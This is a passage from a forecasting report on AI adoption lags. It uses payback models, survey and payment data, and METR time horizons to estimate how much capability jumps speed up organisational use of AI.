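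A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same delay twice. The Census Bureau's adoption curve already includes the time a firm spent before it first used AI, so the forecaster should add only the time for later steps. If first use comes after budget and review, the software firm has eight months left, three for checking and five for redesign. Half of American firms are projected to be using AI by late December 2028, and adding eight months gives August 2029 as the date when half would have redesigned their work.

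That date is far too early for a central forecast. It assumes that every firm expands its use of AI without pausing after first use, and does so as fast as a company whose chief technology officer had set a target and paid for unlimited use. In Britain, half of the firms using AI in 2025 did not expect more of their staff to be using it in one to two years. In the earlier American cases, productivity growth picked up only about 18 years after the first mass-market computers and about 36 years after the first electric motor in a factory.

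Much of the difference probably comes from the redesign step. An organisation can schedule a security review because somebody has done one before. Nobody yet knows what new process co-invention will produce, and the first attempt may fail, so the organisation cannot schedule it in the same way. The critical path still helps to find the step that holds an organisation up, and its total is a reasonable estimate of the shortest time a determined organisation would need. For typical organisations, the forecaster should add the time before they decide to redesign anything, and give the redesign itself a range of years.

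## Adjusting the estimate for a jump in capability

The estimates so far assume that AI keeps improving at about its recent pace. A capability jump breaks that assumption, because it is large relative to the recent trend or makes a new class of tasks feasible. Firms usually adopt sooner after a jump, but it can also make adoption more expensive or give them a reason to wait. How much the timing shifts depends on how many firms were already close to adopting.

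### When adoption pays for itself

Suppose that a firm adopts AI if the savings will repay the cost of integration soon enough for its managers:

integration cost / yearly saving ≤ required payback time

Integration cost includes complementary investment such as training and reorganisation. A firm that would spend $300,000 to save $100,000 a year has a payback time of three years, so it will not adopt if its managers want the money back in two.

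Suppose 100 firms have payback times spread evenly from 0 to 10 years, and each adopts only if its payback time is two years or less. Twenty firms adopt. If a new model doubles every firm's savings, the payback times halve and 40 firms adopt. The number could be very different if the new model also changes the cost of integration.

| Change | Payback times | Firms that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 10 years | 20 |
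| Savings double | 0 to 5 years | 40 |
| Savings double, integration cost rises by half | 0 to 7.5 years | about 27 |
| Savings double, integration cost halves | 0 to 2.5 years | 80 |

The third row could describe an agent that is worth having only if the firm reorganises a whole department around it. The fourth could describe an agent that connects itself to the firm's systems. Both agents double the savings, but the second attracts three times as many firms as the first.

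Real payback times are unlikely to be so evenly spread. Suppose instead that 20 firms have payback times under two years, 60 have between two and four, and 20 have longer ones. Doubling the savings would then bring in 60 new adopters instead of 20. Past adoption figures can't distinguish the two cases, because both start with 20 adopters. Asking firms that rejected AI how close the decision was would help.

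The model can also convert a jump into months. If payback times are evenly spread, half of the firms will have adopted by the time adoption pays for a firm whose payback time was five years at the start. For that to happen, the firm's savings must grow 2.5-fold. If savings double every two years and integration costs stay the same, this takes log₂(2.5) × 24, or about 32 months. Adding ten months for internal steps, as in the earlier software firm example, gives a lag of about 42 months.

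If a jump in capability immediately doubles savings, the lag falls by 24 months, to 18 months. If integration costs also rise by half, the lag falls by only log₂(2/1.5) × 24, or about 10 months, to 32 months. Even 32 months may be too short, since a larger reorganisation would probably take more than the ten months allowed for it.

### The cost of checking

Esposito and Zhang apply a similar test to individual tasks. In their model, a firm gives a task to AI if this costs no more than having a person do it:

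computing cost + cost of review and correction ≤ cost of human work

Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, at a cost of $40. AI can do it with $18 of computing, including failed attempts, and an employee then spends 15 minutes checking the result, which costs $10. The firm pays $28 and saves $12. With an AI equally good at the task, checking could instead take 36 minutes and cost $24. The total would then be $42, more than the cost of doing the task by hand.

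Esposito and Zhang add that if integration requires a fixed investment, the discounted future savings must also cover it. At 10,000 tasks a year, a saving of $12 per task is worth $120,000, so an integration cost of $300,000 has a payback time of 2.5 years (ignoring discounting). A firm that requires payback within two years would decline. Better checking can matter as much as a better model. If it halved the 15-minute checking time, the saving would rise to $17 per task, the payback time would fall below 1.8 years, and the firm would adopt.

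### What else shortens or lengthens the lag

Competition can make a firm adopt AI sooner. A firm whose rivals are using AI to cut prices may lose customers if it does nothing, so it should count the loss it avoids as part of the saving from adoption. Faster adoption doesn't guarantee that anyone else benefits. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that in legal services and scientific research, productivity gains from AI tend to feed arms races between competitors instead of producing value for society.

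More general AI can also reduce the amount of custom software a firm needs. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that large language models have made translation apps almost trivial to build. They did not see the same trend where mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is difficult. The program AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand testing only as far as was safe in each round.

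The essay also argued that products built on AI still need a lot of hand-written code, up to about a million lines for a social media recommendation system. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that models now write much of this code and that some companies write very little by hand. The reply seems right about writing code, which is one part of integration.

AI may also be able to do some of its own integration. In the interview with Patel, Amodei said that a coding agent can rewrite older software that stands in its way, but that somebody has to tell it to and the work still takes time.

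Safety checks can lengthen the lag, especially in medicine. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to one of the tool's inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. They argue that such errors are hard to catch in complex models. They also found that organisations making predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, mostly still use decades-old statistical methods. In these fields, a more capable model could have a longer lag than a simpler one if its errors are harder to find.

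Computing power may be scarce too. In Esposito and Zhang's model, suppliers can provide more of it only at a rising price, so each new user makes AI a little more expensive for everyone else. In the example above, a two-thirds increase in the price of computing would raise the AI's total cost from $28 to $40 and eliminate the saving.

The supply of computing power can't grow quickly after an unexpected jump in capability. Amodei said that data centres take a year or two to build. He also said that Anthropic does not buy enough capacity for its fastest possible growth, because it would go bankrupt if it bought enough for $1 trillion of yearly revenue and received $800 billion. Adoption after a jump would therefore be limited at first by the computing power that companies had ordered for slower growth.

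A developer may also restrict access to a new model. If most firms have to wait six months for it, their time from announcement to adoption grows by up to six months. They can recover some of that time by preparing their data and getting approvals while they wait.

### Waiting for the next model

Some firms delay adopting a technology because they expect a better one. Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On technological expectations* (1983) that economists had neglected how these expectations affect when firms adopt. Behaviour that looks irrational if we assume technology stands still can make sense given the improvements a firm expects.

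Suppose AI would save a firm 100 a year. Integration costs 200 now but will cost only 80 next year, because the next model will do more of the work. If the firm waits a year, it loses 100 in savings but spends 120 less on integration, so it gains 20. Its payback time today is two years, so it could pass a two-year test and still be better off waiting. The threshold model overstates adoption when many firms are in this position.

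The firm has no reason to wait a second year, because once integration costs 80, further delay can save at most 80 and the firm would still forgo 100.

The firm also has to be fairly sure that the cheaper model will arrive next year. The expected saving from waiting is 120 multiplied by the probability that it does, so waiting is worthwhile only if that probability is above 100/120, or about 83%. If a new model has just doubled the savings to 200 a year, waiting gives up 200 to save 120, so the firm should adopt immediately. A jump in capability therefore encourages adoption once it has happened, but can delay adoption while firms are expecting it, so a developer that promotes its next model may slow adoption of the current one.

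Weiss (1994) modelled firms that expect the best available technology to improve, and found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument that such firms may delay adoption. The study long predates modern AI, and the argument doesn't apply equally to all AI products. A chatbot subscriber usually gets the next model automatically, so gains nothing by waiting. Waiting makes most sense for expensive integration that a firm would have to repeat for the next model. Firms have less reason to delay cleaning up their data, which is likely to be useful with any model.

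*Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of economic research, describes models in which skills are specific to one technology, which makes switching to a better one less worthwhile. A firm that adopts one kind of agent early, and trains its staff and builds its procedures around it, might therefore be slow to adopt a very different kind.

### A shorter lag and a wider gap

As an earlier example showed, the deployment gap can widen even while organisations adopt AI faster. If capability doubles at regular intervals, instead of rising by a fixed number of points a year, the gap, measured in doublings, is the adoption lag divided by the doubling time.

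| | Before the speed-up | After the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | 24 months | 18 months |
| Time for capability to double | 8 months | 4 months |
| Deployment gap | 3 doublings | 4.5 doublings |
| Best AI compared with AI in use | 8 times as capable | about 23 times as capable |

The gap grows because the lag falls by only a quarter while the doubling time falls by half. To keep the gap at three doublings, organisations would have to cut the lag to 12 months.

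When AI capability starts doubling every four months instead of every eight, the gap between the newest AI and the AI an organisation uses widens gradually. For an organisation with an 18-month lag, the gap is 2.25 doublings before the change. Six months after the change, the lag covers six months of fast progress and twelve months of slow progress, so the gap is 6/4 + 12/8 = 3 doublings. It reaches 4.5 doublings only after 18 months. From then on, the AI the organisation uses also doubles in capability every four months, but the gap stays at 4.5 doublings.

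The doubling times in this example are fairly close to real estimates. Sarma and colleagues cite work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take human professionals. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and recent data suggested that growth was speeding up. With a 24-month lag, a seven-month doubling time gives a gap of about 3.4 doublings. But a task that is twice as long is not necessarily twice as valuable, so this gap does not measure how much money organisations are losing.

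### Do institutions or missing capabilities slow adoption?

The speed of adoption after a jump strongly affects employment. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts paid working hours by 4.6%. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours dip by only about 0.25%. Experts disagree about whether to expect sudden or gradual adoption, and much of their disagreement is about the cost of integration and whether better AI would reduce it.

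Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each industry, and sometimes each organisation, has to learn separately how to use AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that AI often speeds up work that earlier software had already made efficient, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the rest. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued again in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change would limit the pace more than AI capabilities would.

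In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that these bottlenecks become more important as AI improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of approval becomes the limit. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test and approve. Making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 7.3, and even instant discovery would leave seven. Cowen is still optimistic about AI and expects it to spread faster than electricity did.

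Amodei's figures for coding provide some support for this view. In early 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, but Amodei estimated that coding models made the overall work only 15 to 20% faster. However, he put the speedup at about 5% six months earlier, and that rapid increase is evidence for the other side.

The data on first use support Narayanan and Kapoor less well. Their essay suggested that, depending on the measure, generative AI might have spread much more slowly than the personal computer. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that close to 53% of the population had adopted it within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than either the computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A year after its fast start, ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million users to 200 million. The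 share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

Those examples are now old. Generative AI's share of work hours has since grown quickly, but it is still only 6.3%, so these numbers don't clearly support either side.

Another objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor chose the wrong reference class. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares AI with social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years. The comparison is reasonable for first use, but people could adopt a smartphone without reorganising their workplaces. The reply also accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion". Its main objection is to their view that AI is comparable to past technologies at all.

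Public attitudes could slow adoption further. Lambert (2026) argues in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that society resists change more than it did in earlier eras, and that most people have received few tangible new goods from AI.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, dismisses the slow-diffusion explanation as "cope" for models that can't yet do the work. One of his examples is a biologist's task of deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told him that training a model for this would be easy. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that the next small task would need another round of training, whereas a human assistant can learn such things on the job. He also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy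 immediately and argues that human-level AI could do the same.

The immigrant comparison is weaker than it looks. An excellent foreign surgeon may still have to wait for a licence before operating, for reasons unrelated to skill. Immigrants also arrive in an economy that already has employment contracts, references and rules about who is liable for mistakes, while many organisations would still have to work out the equivalents for AI.

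Comparing organisations that can buy the same product is a better test, because the product's capability is the same for all of them. Missing capability can't easily explain why large companies adopt Claude Code later than start-ups. But a delay of months is small compared with the shortfall that concerned Patel, who put AI companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude below what knowledge workers earn. ChatGPT Enterprise use accelerated across customers at the same time in early 2026, which is some evidence for Patel's view, since a better model or product may have removed a limit they all shared.

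Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the lag. Missing capability can explain why nobody hands over a job, and organisational delay can explain why some firms hand it over later than others. Patel's expectations for the technology have since become much bolder. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), Patel forecast superintelligence by 2030, but still maintained that current models are less productive because they learn poorly.

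### Could AI remove its own obstacles?

Amodei expects diffusion to be "extremely fast, but not instant". Anthropic's yearly revenue grew from nothing to about $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to 10 billion in 2025. By his account, even the AI he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would increase revenue perhaps three- to tenfold a year. He thought such AI might be only one to two years away, but that trillions of dollars in revenue could take another one or two years, or conceivably five.

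Revenue is a poor guide to how widely AI has spread, because a few customers can account for much of it, as the very uneven spending on Ramp suggests. Amodei also has a commercial interest in predicting fast adoption. The decision about data centres is more informative than the revenue forecast, since Anthropic would lose a lot of money if it were wrong. The company has prepared for very fast growth without making its survival depend on it.

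Others think that sufficiently capable AI would remove most of the delay. Sarma and colleagues attribute this view to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and the researcher Tom Davidson. Aschenbrenner argues that such systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own deployment. In Davidson's model, even partial automation of mental work produces feedback that speeds up later adoption. Competition between companies and between countries would add pressure to adopt. If this is right, estimates based on earlier technologies are too long.

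The critical path for the hospital in the earlier example, whose figures are invented, took 32 months. If AI halved the time for every step except getting the budget and passing legal and security review, the total would be 1.5 + 9 + 4 + 6 = 20.5 months, including nine for the review. Even if AI reduced those other steps to nothing, the hospital would still need nine months. To go faster, the people responsible for the review would have to change how they work or let AI do part of it, and they might refuse however capable it was. Sarma and colleagues list further obstacles that intelligence alone may not remove, including liability, the need to build physical infrastructure, and opposition from workers and the public.

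These obstacles would not delay misuse in the same way because, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) note, attackers don't have to go through organisational adoption.

### What would settle the dispute

The evidence that Sarma and colleagues review is mixed. Consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but performed substantially worse on tasks outside them. A study of Denmark found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. In a METR trial with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. Amodei dismissed the idea that Anthropic's engineers could be making the same mistake, saying that the company sees the results in the models it launches every few months. All three studies used tools that are now well out of date, so they are better evidence that productivity is hard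 to measure than of what current AI can do.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that more data of this kind will settle the matter. Rapid uptake suggests that the barriers are low, but the absence of a large economic effect could mean that integration is slow, or that firms are still investing in the early part of a productivity J-curve. Supporters of rapid diffusion can also say that today's systems are too weak to test their claim. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the question may stay open until far more capable systems exist and people can observe whether the barriers still slow adoption, or until researchers have a theory of how much capability it would take to overcome them.

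Such systems might come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes in a footnote that its thesis is more likely to be wrong if this happens. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. Experts disagree about the odds. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

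A forecaster needs a second probability, for what would happen to adoption after an intelligence explosion. The next table uses invented figures for the chance that a typical firm has reorganised its work around AI by 2032. Without an intelligence explosion, the chance is 30%. With one, it is 80% if AI can overcome most of the barriers to adoption and 40% if it can't.

| Chance of an explosion | AI overcomes most barriers | Most barriers remain |
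|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40% | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 30 = 32% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55% | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 35% |

Raising the chance of a jump in capability from 20% to 50% adds only three percentage points to the forecast if most barriers to adoption remain, but fifteen if AI can overcome them. A forecaster who spends all their effort estimating when the jump will happen may therefore be neglecting the more important question of whether AI can overcome those barriers.

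Forecasters can start collecting evidence on the barriers to adoption before any jump in capability. With each new generation of models, they can record how long integration takes for the same type of project, timing the technical work and the approvals separately. If only the technical work gets faster, approvals will eventually account for most of the lag, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies. If approvals also get faster, because reviewers trust AI to do more of the checking or competition forces them to hurry, the case for rapid diffusion becomes much stronger.

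## Checking the adjustment against recent AI releases

If capability jumps shorten the adoption lag, people should take up AI faster after a jump than before it, especially for work that the new AI does much better. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the improvement in coding agents from late 2025 through 2026 are two recent tests of this. Use grew quickly in both cases, but better AI explains less of the growth than one might infer from AI companies' revenue.

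### The launch of ChatGPT

ChatGPT's launch is a poor date for a capability jump. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had finished training in early 2022, and developers could already pay to use similar models. The clearest change in November 2022 was to the product, which let anyone use such a model for free on a web page. METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, is hard to use for dating the jump because its estimates for early models are shaky. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

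Few people measured AI adoption before ChatGPT's launch. The quarterly worker survey has covered generative AI only since August 2024, so it has no baseline from before the launch. Payment records go back further, and JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) follows payments to AI services from 2019. FRED Blog notes that the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI jumped in the months after the launch. Part of that jump occurred because OpenAI began selling a ChatGPT subscription in February 2023, which gave businesses something new to buy.

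By late 2024, 27% of American workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024). That is very fast growth for a two-year-old product, but the measured economic effects were small. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of AI use to Danish employment records and used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Most employers in exposed occupations had started chatbot initiatives, and workers reported benefits. Yet the study ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after the launch. The records would not show whether workers produced more in the same hours for the same pay, so the result is weak evidence about output.

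### Dating the improvement in coding agents

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*) and later raised the estimate by 11%, to about 5 hours 20 minutes. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

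METR puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. At that pace, the time horizon would have grown from 5 hours 20 minutes to a little under 8 hours in ten weeks, so Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 1.5 times what the trend predicted. But the 95% interval around METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to more than 20, so measurement error could explain the difference. Metavert reports that METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, which suggests the longest estimates are too high.

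A capability jump can also be an improvement that makes a new class of tasks feasible, and the evidence for this kind of jump is better. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, which people now use for other office work as well as coding. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for OpenAI or had ties to the company. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent Codex at least one task estimated to take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. An automated classifier estimated these times from the text of the requests, so the figures measure what people asked Codex to do, whether or not it succeeded.

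Late November 2025 is therefore a reasonable starting date for the jump, although the improvement continued for months. The time horizon is less useful for dating later steps because METR has not published time horizons for several newer models.

### Computer workers and everyone else

The worker survey's November 2025 round is the last one before Opus 4.5 could have had much effect. The next table compares the average quarterly change between February and November 2025 with the change between November 2025 and May 2026. The data come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026), its companion *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, and their adoption series. "Computer workers" are people in computer and mathematical occupations.

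| Group and measure | Feb 2025 | Nov 2025 | May 2026 | Points per quarter before | Points per quarter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers: use AI for work | 32.7% | 40.7% | 45.2% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| All workers: hours saved | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Computer workers: use AI for work | 54.7% | 72.9% | 77.6% | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer workers: hours spent using AI | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.1% | 0.02 | 2.7 |
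| Computer workers: hours saved | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Business and finance: hours spent using AI | 2.4% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Business and finance: hours saved | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.59 | −0.19 |
| Managers: hours saved | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Office support: hours saved | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Across all workers, reported time savings rose from 1.6% of work hours in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026. About 70% of that rise had happened by November 2025, so better agents in 2026 can't have caused most of it. The share of workers using AI grew fastest in the quarter to November 2025, as Allen points out, and neither of the next two quarters matched it.

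Computer workers are the only group whose hours of AI use clearly accelerated. The share of their working time spent using AI barely changed between February and November 2025, then rose by more than half in six months, about twice the largest earlier two-quarter rise. The number of users grew more slowly than before, probably because nearly three-quarters of computer workers were already using AI.

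Yet the time they saved grew only slightly faster than before. Checking an agent's work may take up much of the gain. The survey may also miss some of it, because the highest answer it offers is "more than 4 additional hours" of work in the previous week, so a programmer who saved fifteen hours would give the same answer as one who saved five. The figures for hours of use also leave out agents that run unattended.

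These occupational figures are noisy because the samples are small. The four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026 reached 13,920 workers in total (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). Computer workers make up roughly 4% of the American workforce, so each survey included perhaps 140 of them, and the share using AI could easily be off by six percentage points. For architects and engineers, the reported time saved fell from 3.2% to 1.4% in one quarter of 2025 and was 3.9% two quarters later. Bick and colleagues also do not adjust these series for seasonal changes.

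A difference-in-differences estimate of the agents' effect depends heavily on the comparison group. After November 2025, hours of use rose by 5.5 points among computer workers and by 0.9 points in business and finance, so the simple estimate is 4.5 points. That estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, but they didn't in 2025, when hours of use in business and finance tripled. If each group had instead continued its own 2025 trend, the estimate would be 7.9 points. Scientists would be an even worse comparison group. Their hours of use rose from 6.1% to 10.1% over the same six months, perhaps because many write code.

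### Why tokens and spending grow faster than users

AI companies often report growth in tokens. The number of tokens depends on how many people use AI, how many tasks each person gives it, and how many tokens each task takes. Agents use far more tokens per task because they read files, run programs and retry failed steps.

Johnston and colleagues report that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, from a low base. In June, 17.3% of users in outside organisations had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but Codex produced 63.3% of the text those organisations generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined.

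Suppose such an organisation has 1,000 users, all of whom use ChatGPT, and together they generate 100 million tokens. The 173 Codex users generate 63.3 million tokens with the agent, or about 366,000 each. Chat accounts for the other 36.7 million, or about 37,000 per user. A Codex user generates about ten times as many tokens with the agent as the average user does with the chatbot. Assuming that Codex did not replace any chat, it raised the organisation's total from 36.7 million to 100 million tokens, a factor of 2.7, without adding any users.

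A few heavy users can also account for much of an aggregate figure. Among engineers at outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. In legal work, the shares were 17.6% and 1.9%.

Spending is just as concentrated. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses on Ramp account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. If those businesses doubled their spending and no others changed theirs, the revenue would rise by 80%, but the share of businesses using AI would stay the same. Median spending among the top 1% of firms rose quickly, from $7,400 per employee in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*, 2026) to $10,200 in October.

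The extra tokens don't seem to come mainly from agents that work around the clock. If they did, Sunday would account for about a seventh (14%) of each week's tokens. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share on Ramp fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The test could miss agents that run unattended on work that arrives only on weekdays, but the result fits the survey evidence that people's working hours still limit how much firms use AI.

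### Payments and developers' revenue

Ramp's monthly data show hardly any acceleration in the share of businesses paying for AI. The share was 44.8% in October 2025, up 0.9 points from the previous month, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. It rose to 56.8% over the following year, an average of 1.0 point a month. One month of growth is a weak baseline, but a large acceleration would still be visible.

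The jump is easier to see in the share of businesses paying each AI company. The share paying Anthropic rose from 14.3% to 44.8% in that year, with especially fast growth in early 2026, while the share paying OpenAI rose only from 35.8% to 40.6%. Even if every business that began paying for AI that year chose Anthropic, they would account for only about 12 of the roughly 30 points it gained. The rest must have come from businesses that already paid for some form of AI. A better coding agent seems to have changed what existing customers bought more than it brought in new ones.

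Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, mostly before Opus 4.5 was released. At that pace, about 21% a month, yearly revenue of $9 to 10 billion would rise by around $2 billion in a month. Amodei told Patel that the company added "another few billion" in January 2026. Growth that month was therefore on trend or somewhat above it, and crediting the whole increase to the new agents would ignore the growth already under way.

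OpenAI's sales to businesses have been weaker recently. Businesses on Ramp spent 6.2% less on OpenAI in November 2026 than in October, but 5.5% more on Anthropic, according to Kharazian's *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026). One month is weak evidence, especially since Thanksgiving reduced spending in November. In October, token spending had grown faster at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%). The figures also exclude consumers and businesses that don't use Ramp, so they are only a rough guide to either company's total revenue.

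A developer's revenue can also stall or fall while use keeps growing, if prices are falling. In the four weeks to 23 October 2026, token volume rose by 37.1% among the businesses whose use Ramp tracks, but spending on tokens rose by only 8.9% because the average price fell by about 21%. At that lower price, a 6.2% fall in spending would still have left token volume nearly a fifth higher.

### Separating capability from everything else

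Better models arrived alongside several other changes that could also have increased adoption.

- **Price.** Falling token prices make more tasks worth giving to an agent, even if the agent is no better than before. Researchers should compare groups that pay the same price per task.
- **Product design.** Claude Code was already on sale when Opus 4.5 came out. But OpenAI launched Codex apps for macOS and Windows during the first half of 2026, which made the agent much easier for people who never use a terminal. Non-developers using Codex through organisations had grown 189-fold since August 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. The apps may have contributed as much to that as the models did.
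- **Free access and bundling.** OpenAI also opened Codex to people on its free and low-cost plans. Users of free tools raise the figures in worker surveys but not in Ramp's data, so the two can move apart for reasons unrelated to capability.
- **Employer pressure.** Meta introduced an internal leaderboard of employees' token use in April 2026, as The Next Web reported. A leaderboard like that rewards people for using more tokens, whether or not they get more done.

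Codex use among OpenAI's staff shows how much these conditions matter. Staff had the same models as outside customers, but they also had no usage limits and plenty of help from colleagues. Codex produced 99.8% of their tokens, compared with 63.3% at outside organisations. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined adoption, use would be similar wherever the same model was available.

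Even at OpenAI, people adopted Codex at different times. By January 2026, engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to it, while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Those departments reached about 20% in early April, then rose to 75% within a month, during a company-wide effort that included training. The models also improved over those months, so we can't tell how much of the rise the training caused.

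The best way to isolate the effect of capability would be an experiment inside a large employer. The employer would give the new model to a random half of its teams and keep the other half on the old one, with the same app, price, training and instructions from managers. Any later difference in hours of use or finished work would come from the model. Teams would have to be far enough apart not to copy each other's habits, since colleagues' use strongly predicts whether someone tries an agent.

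Without an experiment, researchers could compare the use of AI for different tasks within the same firms. They would need some tasks at which the new model improved greatly and others at which it improved very little, with AI use for both growing in parallel for several quarters before the release. Even then, the effect could spread to the tasks that improved little. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* finds that people experienced with AI use it for more of their other tasks. If programmers learn to delegate code and then start delegating reports, a comparison of coding with report-writing will underestimate the new model's effect.

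### How large an adjustment?

To express the computer workers' gain in months, we need to estimate how their use would have grown without better agents. Their hours of use were flat in 2025, and extending that trend would make the gain look enormous. The whole workforce is a more cautious benchmark. Its hours of use rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about a year and a half (FRED Blog), or roughly 33% a year.

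Between November 2025 and May 2026, computer workers' hours of use grew by 57%. At the benchmark pace of 33% a year, that growth would have taken about 19 months instead of six, so use reached that level about 13 months early. Averaging several surveys reduces the noise and gives a much smaller estimate. The average rose 29%, from 10.4% in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026, which would have taken about 11 months at the benchmark pace. The midpoints of those periods are nine months apart, so use was only about two months early.

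For software work, a reasonable adjustment is therefore to bring forecasts of deeper use forward by about six months, with a range from zero to about a year. The earlier worked example, in which a sudden doubling of savings shortened the lag by 24 months, looks too optimistic for the first half-year after a jump. The version in which integration costs also rose is closer, with the lag shortened by 10 months. Lower prices and better apps account for some of the six months, but the next jump will probably bring those too.

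For other work, the evidence doesn't yet justify adjusting the central forecast. Time savings in office support grew faster after November 2025, but from a very low level, and savings in business and finance fell. The main reason to allow for an earlier date is that the Census Bureau's count of firms using AI grew faster during 2026. Projecting from only the most recent pace moved the date when half of firms will use AI from December 2028 to June 2028, so six months is a sensible upper limit on the adjustment for now.

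Better models may also do little to increase adoption where something else is holding people back. Bick and colleagues found no task for which more than 70% of the workers who do it use AI, so many people are not using AI for work it already helps others do. Clerical workers use AI less than predicted from their tasks, and Bick and colleagues suggest limited technical skills and data privacy rules as possible reasons. Only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks use it, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*.

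| Stage | Software work | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| First use | No change | No change; at most six months earlier |
| Hours of use | About six months earlier; range from zero to a year | No change yet |
| Reorganised work and higher productivity | No change yet | No change yet |

These adjustments shift an existing adoption curve by a number of months, so they suit better versions of products that people can already buy. A jump that comes with the first cheap, easy-to-use product of its kind, such as ChatGPT, needs a new curve.

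## Combining expert forecasts and scoring them

Two past releases are too few to show how often capability jumps happen or how much the next one will affect adoption, so a forecaster must rely partly on judgement. Several groups now collect experts' judgements as numbers, which others can combine and later compare with survey results.

### What 339 experts expected

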